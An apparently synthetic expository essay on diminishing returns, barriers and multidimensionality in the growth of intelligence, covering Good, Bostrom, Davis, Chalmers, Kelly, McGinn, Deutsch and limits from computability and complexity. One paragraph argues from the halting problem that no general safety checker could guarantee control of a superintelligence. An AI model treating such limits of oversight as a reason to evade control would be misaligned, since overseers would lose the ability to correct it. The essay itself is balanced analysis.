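# Diminishing Returns and Unknown Barriers in the Growth of Intelligence

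## The claim and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all areas of thought that matter. Since the 1960s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether anyone could build one, and how soon it might follow a machine of roughly human ability. Some critics suspect that each gain in intelligence is harder to achieve than the last, or that thinking beyond the human level runs into unknown obstacles. Others doubt that "intelligence" is a single thing that anyone could keep increasing. Their opponents answer that a sufficiently able machine could work on improving itself, and that each improvement would help it make the next.

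### Good's argument and Bostrom's formula

The idea of self-feeding progress goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

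Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because people can produce human brains far more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a bad investment, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He did not derive the factor of two; he was guessing that, near the human level, doubling the input produces an enormous gain.

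The argument depends on something like that guess, because a machine can be better by any amount, however small. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine in the line is better than the one that designed it, as Good requires, but the total gain stays below 20 points. An explosion also requires that the improvements not shrink too fast.

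The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this issue a name in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the intelligence of a system and *dI/dt* is the rate at which it rises. *O* is optimisation power, the effort that human programmers or the system itself put into making the system smarter. *R* is recalcitrance, the amount of effort needed for each unit of improvement. If recalcitrance doubles and the effort stays the same, intelligence rises half as fast.

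Recalcitrance varies by route. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, lists his estimates. Better public health and diet raise human intelligence with steeply diminishing returns. Genetic enhancement should get easier as methods improve and then harder again. Computer hardware may offer little resistance, at least for a while, because a project can buy more of it. Bostrom also expects effort to jump at what he calls the crossover, the point beyond which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement. He concludes that going from a human-level machine to superintelligence will probably take between minutes and years, though he does not rule out decades or longer.

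The guide reconstructs this reasoning in ten steps, one of which is the claim that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. Diminishing returns and unknown barriers would threaten this step. The guide's author found the overall argument unconvincing, but mainly because of an earlier step.

The guide calls the formula true by definition, and Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, notes that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities. The formula yields a prediction only with an added assumption about how *O* and *R* change as *I* rises. Benthall works through two cases. In both, the system puts part of its intelligence into improving itself while outsiders contribute a constant amount, so *O = aI + b*. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, so that *R = cI + d*,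 the rate of improvement approaches the fixed value *a/c*, and intelligence grows steadily without an explosion.

Suppose *O* grows in proportion to *I*, and *R* grows in proportion to *I* raised to some power *r* greater than zero. Then *dI/dt* is proportional to *I* to the power 1 − *r*, and over time *I* grows like *t* to the power 1/*r*. With *r* = 1/2, intelligence grows like *t*² and keeps accelerating. With *r* = 1, it grows in a straight line, as Benthall found. With *r* = 2, it grows like the square root of *t*, ever more slowly but without limit. Returns diminish in all of these cases, since each unit of effort adds less intelligence as *I* rises. So diminishing returns do not by themselves rule out accelerating progress, which depends on how fast returns diminish compared with the growth in effort.

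Benthall's claim that Bostrom does not mention the possibility of recalcitrance rising with intelligence seems too strong. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to one of Bostrom's reviewers, quotes a passage in which Bostrom concedes that recalcitrance would stop being constant as a system neared the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". Both men accept that recalcitrance rises eventually, but they disagree about whether it rises early enough to matter.

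### Four claims that people run together

Doubts about the explosion argument usually draw on one or more of these claims:

- Intelligence is not one quantity. Minds have many abilities, and no single number ranks every mind against every other.
- Returns to added input diminish. Each further unit of computing power, data or research effort buys a smaller gain than the last, though gains continue.
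- A qualitative barrier lies somewhere above the human level. More of the same input does not get past it, although a different method might.
- A very capable system could lack a basic capacity, one that practically every person has.

None of these four claims entails any of the others, although they are easy to confuse. For each one, we can imagine a situation in which it is true and the other three are false.

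Suppose intelligence consists of separate skills, such as arithmetic, navigation and persuasion, rather than one quantity. Two minds could then each be better than the other at something. Each skill could still improve by the same amount for every unit of effort, without end, so returns would hold steady and there would be no barrier. If every skill also required the same elementary capacities, no capable system would have a basic gap.

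Suppose that intelligence is a single score, that a system with a higher score can do everything a system with a lower one can, and that every further ten points take ten times as much effort as the ten before. Progress becomes very difficult but never stops. Now suppose instead that each unit of effort raises the score by the same amount until it is well above the best human's, after which more effort adds nothing until somebody invents a new method. That is a barrier without diminishing returns, because under diminishing returns the gains shrink but continue.

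The missing capacity is harder to isolate from the question of whether intelligence is one quantity. A gap in an otherwise brilliant system proves that intelligence is many things only if "one quantity" means that all abilities rise together. Someone could instead hold that intelligence is a single general power of learning, and that a mind picks up particular capacities when its experience calls for them. A superb learner with experience only of text might then lack something that babies acquire by watching toys, even if its power of learning rose steadily with input and met no barrier. Bostrom's argument does not require all abilities to rise together either. As MIRI points out, he treats the single number as a simplification and says that a profile across many abilities could replace it. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, objects that the conclusion depends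 on the simplification more than Bostrom admits.

### Three curves

Diminishing returns and barriers are easy to define but hard to tell apart in data. In an invented example, three systems take a test of ability, and their builders multiply the input by ten at each step.

| Input | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 100 | 30 | 17.5 | 20 |
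| 1,000 | 40 | 18.75 | 20 |

System A shows diminishing returns without a limit. Its second ten points required 9 extra units of input, its third 90 and its fourth 900, but enough additional input always raises the score further. System B approaches a ceiling, a level that performance cannot pass whatever the input. Its gains halve at each step, so its score approaches 20 but never reaches it. System C faces a qualitative barrier. Its builders raise the input a hundredfold beyond the second step and gain nothing. When they change the method and keep the input at 1,000, the score jumps to 35.

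A researcher who stopped after two steps would have scores of 10 and 20 for both A and C, and could not tell which was about to stall. A third reading separates those two, but it may not be enough to identify B. A fourth system, whose gain at each step is ten divided by the step number, would gain 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 points, for scores of 10, 15, 18.3 and 20.8. At the third step it is less than one point above B, which is within the error of many real tests, yet its score has no upper limit.

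Readings taken with one method also cannot distinguish a barrier from a ceiling. Before the change of method, the flat stretch in C looks exactly like a ceiling at 20, and only a success with another method shows that it was not one. Failures with other methods are weaker evidence, because the method that would work may not have been tried. The test may also have only 20 questions, in which case the score stops rising because it has reached the maximum, and we can't infer anything about the ability from the flat line.

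### Object permanence

Testing the claim about missing capacities requires a specific capacity. One such capacity is object permanence, the ability to represent an object as still existing, and as being somewhere, while one cannot perceive it. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget made it central to the study of infancy. He noticed that if an adult covers an attractive toy with a cloth, a baby younger than about nine months doesn't try to lift the cloth, even though the baby can lift a cloth and grasp a toy. Piaget concluded that, for young infants, an object stops existing when it goes out of sight, and a new one comes into being when it returns. On his account, infants begin to treat objects as permanent at around nine months, when they start to search. They keep track of an object through a series of hiding places only later, first when they can see it move and then when they cannot.

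Later researchers mostly confirmed Piaget's observations but disputed his interpretation. To find a toy under a cloth, a baby has to move the cloth in order to reach the toy, and infants generally cannot chain actions in this way until about nine months. A younger baby who doesn't search for the toy might still know it is there.

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, devised a test that required no reaching. They sat 21 infants, on average 5 months and 12 days old, in front of a wooden screen that swung towards and away from them through a half-circle, like a drawbridge. Once the infants had lost interest, defined as a fall of at least half in looking time, the experimenters put a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped at 120 degrees, where it would touch the box, and came back. In the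 impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, as though the box had gone, then came back to reveal the box in its original place. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror and a second, identical screen.

Observers who could not see the display timed how long each infant looked. The infants had already grown bored with the full swing, so a baby who had forgotten the box should have preferred the shorter, newer movement. Instead, the infants looked longer at the full swing, which should have been impossible with the box in the way. When the experimenters repeated the procedure with 22 other infants and put the box to one side, out of the screen's path, those infants showed no overall preference.

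This is a violation-of-expectation test: it compares the response to a possible event with the response to an impossible one, in order to infer what the subject expected. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, used it on younger babies, this time with a platform that lowered the box out of the way and a control condition with no box. These were the average looking times in seconds:

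| Infants | Full swing | Shorter swing |
|---|---|---|
| About 4½ months, box behind screen (12 infants) | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| About 4½ months, no box (12 infants) | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| About 3½ to 4 months, box, quick to lose interest (9 infants) | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| About 3½ to 4 months, box, slow to lose interest (11 infants) | 23.5 | 27.7 |

The result for the youngest group calls for some caution because those infants as a whole showed no reliable preference, and Baillargeon divided them into quick and slow only after looking at the data. She then ran 24 more infants of about 3½ months, divided them the same way, and again found the effect only in the quick ones.

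Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) concluded that novelty and familiarity explain the drawbridge result, without any knowledge of hidden objects. They varied how much the infants had seen of the swinging screen beforehand, and infants with less exposure were more likely to prefer the familiar rotation. Other experimenters have since dropped the familiarisation phase and still found longer looks at impossible events, which weakens this explanation as a general one. Even so, a long look is weak evidence of what a baby understands. Baillargeon warned that infants of 3½ months may not conceive of hidden objects as richly as older ones do. Infants who pass her test of object permanence also fail another, because they will not search for an object under a cloth until about five months later.

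Psychologists disagree about the age, but on all of these accounts object permanence arrives within roughly the first year, long before arithmetic or chess. It also seems to support much of what comes later. Baillargeon and colleagues agreed with Piaget that permanence is inseparable from an infant's wider knowledge of how objects behave in space and time. Anyone who loses track of a ball behind a sofa cannot work out where it will emerge or what it will hit. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of tests for AI systems based on developmental psychology, places permanence in the earliest of Piaget's four broad stages of childhood and treats such early knowledge as the foundation of complex reasoning. That is a theory of how human minds develop, and it might not apply to a machine that acquires its abilities in a different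 order. A machine that excelled at advanced work but lost track of hidden objects would be failing at something human infants can do, so its failure would be little evidence about barriers above the human level.

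## Philosophical arguments about whether intelligence is one quantity

### Davis's review of Bostrom

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015. Bostrom's formula gives each system a single level of intelligence. Davis objected to this simplification, arguing that without it there is much less reason to expect a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence.

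Some quantities behave as the formula requires. Processing speed, brain size and memory capacity each have a definite value, and engineers know how to give a machine more speed and memory. But Davis pointed out that nobody knows how these quantities relate to intelligence. Biologists can't compare brain size with intelligence across species, because they have no useful measure of animal intelligence. Davis also thought such quantities do little to explain why some people are cleverer than others. If he is right, an engineer who doubles a machine's memory can't infer how much more intelligent it has become.

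Bostrom had repeated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between a man and a mouse. Davis agreed, but he rejected Bostrom's inference that AI developers will need much longer to get from mouse to man than from an average man to Einstein. He argued that a small difference can still be hard to produce. We know less about the mental processes that made Einstein exceptional because they are rare, while scientists can study the processes that everyone shares in almost anyone.

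Davis also denied that making a human-level machine faster would make it superintelligent. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can if given ten times as long, so the extra speed only saves time.

Davis's last comparison concerns what intelligence achieves. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave our species its enormous power over nature. Davis replied that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligent machine to compare to a man as a man does to a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a far bigger brain but doesn't control what mice do. He still held this view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), where he said that Neolithic villagers could kill a genius from 2019, however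 much he knew. This objection would stand even if intelligence were one quantity and rose without limit, because it is about how much power each gain in intelligence brings.

### Bensinger's reply and Chalmers's argument

In MIRI's 2015 reply to Davis, Rob Bensinger denied that Bostrom needs a single number for intelligence. He quoted a passage in which Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455. Bostrom says we would have no idea what such a machine could do, since it might have a set of tricks for intelligence tests and not much else.

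Bensinger also defended the use of rough quantities. He imagined a Sumerian merchant, 5,000 years ago, who predicts that writing will make "society's knowledge level" rise faster and faster. Knowledge isn't one quantity either, and the merchant could not have forecast any particular discovery, but he would have been broadly right. The example shows that a rough quantity can support a good prediction, but not that intelligence is such a quantity. Bensinger also chose a case whose outcome he already knew.

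The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave his better answer in *The Singularity*, with an argument that replaces "intelligence" with two capacities, *G* and *H*. *G* is any capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it is better, in at least the same proportion, at creating further systems that have it. *H* is any capacity we care about, such as skill in science, that rises when *G* rises far enough. Chalmers suggested programming ability as a candidate for *G* and some specific reasoning ability for *H*.

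Suppose that human programmers build a system whose programming ability is 10% greater than theirs. By assumption, its ability to build programmers is also at least 10% greater than theirs, so it can build a successor at least 10% better than itself. The successor can do the same. If *δ* is the ratio between the first machine and its human makers, here 1.1, then after *n* generations

$$G_n \geq \delta^n G_0$$

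and programming ability has risen more than a hundredfold by the 49th generation. *H* rises with it, unless the systems never use their capacities because of a disaster, a ban or a lack of motivation. Bensinger found this version more plausible than Bostrom's.

The argument for an intelligence explosion requires two assumptions, one of which is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that greater ability always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design able systems. He thinks this is the most crucial assumption, and that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural threat to it. For example, gains that halve with each generation would never add up to an explosion.

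Chalmers doubts that returns would fall like this. He argues that even among people, a fairly small difference in design ability can have large effects. He gives the example of Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person designs nothing of importance. But Turing drew on decades of other people's mathematics, so the example overstates how much his own ability contributed. We also can't infer from a comparison between two people how the fortieth machine in a series would compare with the thirty-ninth.

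The thesis also depends on the scale. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. If successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16, each score is double the one before. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the percentage gains shrink from 100% to 50% to 33%. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence. Part of Davis's complaint then applies again, because he doubts that we have any clear idea of what the numbers should be.

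The second assumption is that *G* and *H* are linked. Chalmers requires only that some sufficiently high level of *G* can reach each level of *H*, which leaves open how high *G* must be. If scientific skill rose by one point whenever programming ability rose tenfold, a hundredfold increase in programming ability would raise scientific skill by two points. Chalmers regards the strength of such links as an open question, though he suspects that enough capacities are linked to make an explosion interesting. He adds that a system can create another system with a capacity it lacks itself. The programmers who built the chess computer Deep Blue could not have beaten the world champion themselves.

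Chalmers's version doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, but it still requires a scale for *G*. Bensinger noted in passing that programming ability might divide into parts, such as finding promising code and testing it efficiently. If testing stopped improving, getting better at finding code might not help for long. Chalmers's version has an advantage over Bostrom's because researchers can check its narrower assumptions, for instance by measuring whether better programs are also better at producing programs.

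Bensinger accepted Davis's premise about speed and argued that saving time would be enough. Bostrom estimates that a millionfold speedup over the brain is physically possible, partly because light travels over a million times faster than nerve signals. At that rate, a community of artificial scientists would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. The argument assumes that thinking sets the pace of discovery. Bensinger conceded that if a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, building it might set the pace instead.

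He rejected the elephant comparison because elephants and mice don't differ in the advantages Bostrom lists. No mammal can copy its mind, edit it or run it a million times faster, and evolution would have had trouble producing one that could. Differences among mammals are therefore poor evidence of what such advantages would achieve. This weakens Davis's analogy but doesn't show that Bostrom's is correct.

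Bensinger also argued that if one generation of random genetic recombination could produce an Einstein, deliberate engineering should be able to do much more. Einstein does show that exceptional intelligence doesn't require a new kind of brain. But he was one person among the billions who have lived, and an engineer would still have to find out which differences mattered. Bensinger's argument doesn't answer Davis's point that we know little about those differences.

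### Many abilities and no ladder

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, went further in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, arguing that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He asked readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale. No scientific evidence supports any such ranking. By Kelly's account, a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but squirrels are much worse than people at most other kinds of thinking.

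Kelly expects machines to surpass people in many dimensions, as calculators already have in arithmetic, but he doesn't expect any single machine to do everything better. He compares this to physical work, where after 200 years of industry machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't do each job as well as a specialised one.

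A designer with a fixed budget has to make trade-offs, but one with a bigger budget or better parts can improve everything at once. A modern laptop is faster and has more memory and a sharper screen than one from 1990, although the designers of both had to compromise. A superintelligence would also only need to beat people at each task, not the best specialised machine. Kelly's comparison with physical machines is better evidence, but machines may be specialised partly because few customers want one that can both fell trees and thread needles.

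Kelly's Technium essay also suggests that intelligence may have a limit at or just above the human level, since every other physical quantity seems to be finite. He offers no measurement to support this, and neither does Chalmers, who had earlier argued that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the upper limit so recently.

Kelly also asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential progress in AI. Kurzweil answered that each additional level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity. Kelly took this to mean that effort was growing exponentially while results rose one step at a time. That could be true whether intelligence has one dimension or many.

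Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue more carefully against the single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of both. To turn this into one number, someone must list the possible tasks, weight them and combine the results. They argue that if a "Model X" gives a system a score of 3.56, there will always be an equally plausible Model Y that gives a very different score, so any particular score is arbitrary.

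They use "strange intelligence" to mean a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike our own, with superhuman performance in some areas and subhuman performance in others, sometimes both within the same area. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, whose *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) uses the term "savant system" for an AI that far exceeds people in some respects and has serious deficits in others. Her examples are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can write ten pages in seconds but also fabricate answers. She uses "hyperintelligence" to cover both savant systems and superintelligences.

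Schneider uses this category to question the assumption that AI must become human-like before it becomes superintelligent. Developers have no reason to remove a machine's superhuman skills to make it match a person. They could fix its deficits one by one, and it might then surpass people in every respect without ever having been human-like. She leaves open whether this will happen, and suggests machines might remain poor at reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality.

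Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if abilities can vary separately, a machine's strange mistake reveals only a blind spot. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no person notices, yet an image classifier gives it the wrong label. A program that mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle would have to rank far below us if all minds could be placed on a single scale. But people have blind spots too, as optical illusions show, and nobody takes these as proof that people lack general intelligence. Likewise, a system's failure to keep track of hidden objects would be evidence of a particular gap, not of how its other abilities compare with people's. Successes call for the same caution, since a high IQ score does not show that a machine has the abilities that accompany such a score in people.

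They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines and brains have different architectures. This does not follow from the argument about scales. A different architecture gives us reason to expect machines to have a different profile of abilities, but that profile could still be higher than ours at every point.

### Three invented profiles

A small example is the easiest way to check the argument that superintelligence is impossible because intelligence has many dimensions. Suppose there are only three abilities, each with its own scale from 0 to 10.

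| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| System A | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| System B | 9 | 9 | 6 |

System A is better than the human at the first two abilities and worse at the third, so the two can't be ranked without deciding how much each ability matters. A is a savant system in Schneider's sense. System B is better than the human at every ability, so we can call it superior without adding or weighting the scores. If developers raised A's third score from 1 to 6, A would become B without ever having had the human profile.

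If intelligence were one quantity, any two minds could be ranked. Suppose instead that it has three dimensions. Two minds can't be ranked overall if each exceeds the other in some dimension, but one mind can still exceed another in all three. Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless is therefore correct for a mind that exceeds humans in some dimensions and falls short in others, but false for a mind that exceeds them in all three.

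Weights make the difference precise. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, by Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), discusses a formula that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed as a universal measure:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

Here *π* is an agent, *E* is a set of environments, *V* is how well the agent does in environment *μ*, and *w* is the weight of that environment. We can treat the three abilities as three environments. If the third has weight *w* and the other two share the rest, the human scores 5, A scores 9 − 8*w* and B scores 9 − 3*w*. A scores higher than the human if the third ability has less than half the total weight, and lower if it has more. B never scores below 6, so it scores higher than the human whatever the weights are.

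Oldenburg and colleagues class this formula as an expression of intelligence realism, the view that intelligence is a single universal capacity that science can discover, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. Intelligence pluralists hold that there are many kinds of intelligence, each of which makes sense only in its own context, and that comparing different systems is impossible or meaningless. Researchers can combine the two views, for example by believing in a universal process but testing each ability separately because no good universal test exists yet.

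The two views lead people to interpret the same results differently. Microsoft researchers suggested in 2023 that GPT-4's success across many fields made it an early, incomplete form of general intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had criticised such reasoning in 2021. She quoted the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this reasoning to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

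A thorough pluralist would object to the table itself, because its columns assume that people and machines have the same abilities in different amounts. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have travelled. An animal in a forest does better using landmarks. Realists say both methods solve the problem of planning a path, but pluralists answer that "path planning" is a label observers imposed on two different activities.

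This objection is stronger against claims about how minds work than against claims about what they achieve. We can tell who won a chess game without knowing how the players chose their moves. Chalmers similarly stipulates that, for his argument, intelligence means behaviour and dispositions to behave. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) observes that approaches like Legg and Hutter's allow a machine to be radically non-human and still comparable with people in planning, learning or scientific ability. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If any mental strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, nearly every surviving species qualifies, so the word no longer distinguishes anything.

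If intelligence has many dimensions, superiority in all of them is harder to achieve. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of beating people at any given ability, and that its success at one ability is independent of its success at another. With three abilities, it has a 73% chance of beating people at all of them. With 50, the chance is about 0.5%. But if the abilities always rose and fell together, the chance would stay at 90% for any number of abilities. Kelly's forecast therefore depends on how closely abilities are linked in machines, which only evidence about machines can settle.

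Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, addressed the objection in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, which cites Davis's review as an example of the criticism, they agree that intelligence is not a single quantity. They also accept that more hardware may not always produce a smarter machine, that greater intelligence may not always bring more power, and that progress can hit bottlenecks and plateaus. They deny that any of this puts an obstacle near the human level. They point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans far outclass chimpanzees.

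The chimpanzee comparison shows that a large overall advantage is compatible with intelligence having many dimensions, though not that machines will gain such an advantage over us. It also reveals a further weakness in Kelly's argument, because people have power over other animals without beating them at everything. His squirrel remembers acorns better than any person, but people still decide whether to cut down its tree. System A would not be a superintelligence, but if its third ability were remembering acorns, its low score there would give people little reason to feel safe.

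### Are there thoughts that human minds cannot have?

So far, a superior mind has meant one that does better at things people can also do. Some philosophers think that one kind of mind can also form ideas that another kind never could.

Colin McGinn made this view precise in his 1989 article *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He called a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Rats are closed to some things that monkeys can understand, and monkeys to some things that people can. McGinn saw no reason to think that people can understand everything.

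His main example is consciousness. He thought that some natural property of the brain explains why we are conscious, but that we cannot form an idea of it, although a differently built mind might do so easily. When we look inward, we are aware of our experiences but not of how they depend on the brain. When we examine a brain, we perceive only a physical object in space, and the concepts we introduce to explain what we perceive are also physical.

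Cognitive closure is a qualitative barrier, because more effort by the same kind of mind doesn't overcome it. If McGinn is right, a machine with a different kind of mind could understand things that a faster human mind could not. But there would presumably be things the machine couldn't understand, and humans might be able to understand some of them.

The physicist David Deutsch defended the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He starts from the universality of computation, the principle that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Because brains are physical objects, he holds that such a computer could do whatever any brain does. He adds that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that anyone could explain. Another mind might be faster or hold more in memory, but people could make up both differences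 with computers of their own. He concludes that no mind could understand things forever beyond us, as we understand things beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch likens the belief that part of the world is forever beyond human understanding to belief in the supernatural.

The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from computing to explaining. The universality of computation does not by itself prove that people can understand everything, because a person with a pencil and enough paper could work through any program line by line and have no idea what it was for. Deutsch also relies on the success of science, which has explained stars and atoms although our ancestors never needed to understand either. A follower of McGinn can reply that the record of solved problems contains only problems that people were able to solve.

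The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to McGinn on different grounds, arguing that a monkey can't understand even questions about electrons, whereas people can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness. This makes the analogy with monkeys doubtful, though someone might be able to state a question and still lack the concepts needed to answer it.

Even if Deutsch is right, a large practical gap could remain. The Technium essay objects that computers are equivalent only if we ignore real-world limits on time and memory. A month of thought for Bensinger's millionfold-faster scientists would take a person about 83,000 years. Davis's slow machine could eventually reach the same results, but nobody could wait that long. Deutsch answers that people could use the same fast hardware, which assumes that they have access to it and that the results come in a form they can follow.

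We have no direct test to decide between McGinn and Deutsch. A problem we can't solve and one that is merely very hard would both remain unsolved after centuries of work, and we could tell them apart only if somebody solved the hard one.

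## Mathematical limits on what any mind or machine can compute

The theory of computation that Deutsch relied on also includes proofs that no program can do certain things, however fast or capable the computer. But such a limit counts against superintelligence only if it stops machines near the human level. A limit that applies to both people and machines may still allow machines to become much more capable than people.

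### The halting problem

The halting problem is to work out, from a computer program and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved independently in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly in every case.

If a program H could always correctly determine whether any program halts on a given input, a programmer could use it to build another program, D. D reads the text of any program and runs H to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. D then loops forever if H's answer is yes and halts if it is no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H's answer says it will do. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such program H can exist.

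Correcting H for this one case doesn't help, because there is another D on which the corrected program fails. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) explains that any algorithm for the halting problem gives a wrong answer or no answer in infinitely many cases. It may still be right in many others.

The proof doesn't depend on how clever H is, so it applies even to a superintelligence. People don't appear to be exempt either. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A few lines of code can search for a counterexample and halt on finding one. Anyone who could always tell whether a program halts could settle the conjecture by inspecting those few lines, but nobody has settled it. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human mathematical insight isn't computation, in which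 case the proof would not apply to us directly. But that would not make us able to solve the halting problem. A machine could predict the behaviour of far more programs than we can, but never of all programs.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) used the theorem to argue that nobody could guarantee control of a superintelligence. A program could, for example, run another program, P, and then harm people. It would do harm only if P halts, so a safety checker that worked on every possible program could solve the halting problem. This limits what overseers can check, whether they are people or machines, but it rules out only a checker that works for *every* program. Engineers might still prove that a particular program is safe, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind.

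### Exponential search

Computers can solve many other problems in principle but may take far too long. Suppose a company has *n* parcels of various weights and values, and wants the most valuable load that its van can carry. Each parcel is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ possible loads, and one more parcel doubles the number. This is how many parcels each searcher could handle in about two weeks by checking every load:

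| Searcher | Loads checked per second | Parcels |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 1 | 20 |
| A computer | 1 billion | 50 |
| A computer a million times faster | 1 million billion | 70 |

A million times more computing power adds only 20 parcels, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The returns diminish steeply but have no ceiling, like those of System A in the invented test above.

The van problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for solving every case would yield fast methods for a huge family of other problems. "Fast" here means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

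Adams (2026), who helped to start Facebook's AI research laboratory, argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that the theory of computational hardness is a better guide to what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence, because hardness has a technical definition and "intelligence" does not. This is a fair point, but the definition of hardness is narrow. *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that an NP-hard problem would defeat anyone, "even a superintelligence", who wanted one efficient method that solved arbitrary cases exactly. A delivery company, for example, doesn't need such a method.

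If the parcels weigh whole numbers of kilograms and the van can carry 1,000 kg, a standard method finds the best load for 70 parcels in about 70,000 steps, while checking every load would take more than a billion trillion. The method builds a table of the best value for each total weight, so it never examines most of the combinations. The problem becomes hard when the weights have a great many digits. Even then, other methods are guaranteed to come within 1% of the best value in a reasonable time. Some NP-hard problems, however, are also hard to approximate.

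Finding the lowest-energy shape of a protein is NP-hard in simplified models, yet DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has predicted structures for some 200 million proteins. Its predictions vary in accuracy and aren't guaranteed to be correct. Natural proteins also aren't arbitrary cases of the problem, since a chain that couldn't fold reliably would be of little use to an organism.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that arguments from complexity leave out constant factors, extra resources and the large rewards that a small advantage can bring. The computer in the table is a billion times faster than the person, although both use the same poor method. If two companies bid for a contract, a plan that is 1% cheaper may win the whole contract.

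The reply that typical cases are easier fails when someone picks hard cases on purpose, as cryptographers do. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values. The fastest computer in the table would need about ten million billion years to try them all, so a superintelligence would have to find a flaw in the cipher or steal the key. There are probably many tasks where a superintelligence would do little better than we do. But complexity theory gives no reason to think that science and engineering are generally among them, since people have made progress in both without solving NP-hard problems exactly.

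### Weather and the butterfly effect

Prediction can also fail for want of information. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states grow steadily further apart. If errors double every *d* days, an initial error *δ*₀ reaches the largest tolerable error, *Δ*, after

$$T = d \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

days. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten doubling times, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Or, as the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2008) explained, every halving of the error buys one more period of useful forecast. With a doubling time of three days, instruments a thousand times better would add a month. This formula sets no absolute limit, since a small enough error gives a forecast of any length.

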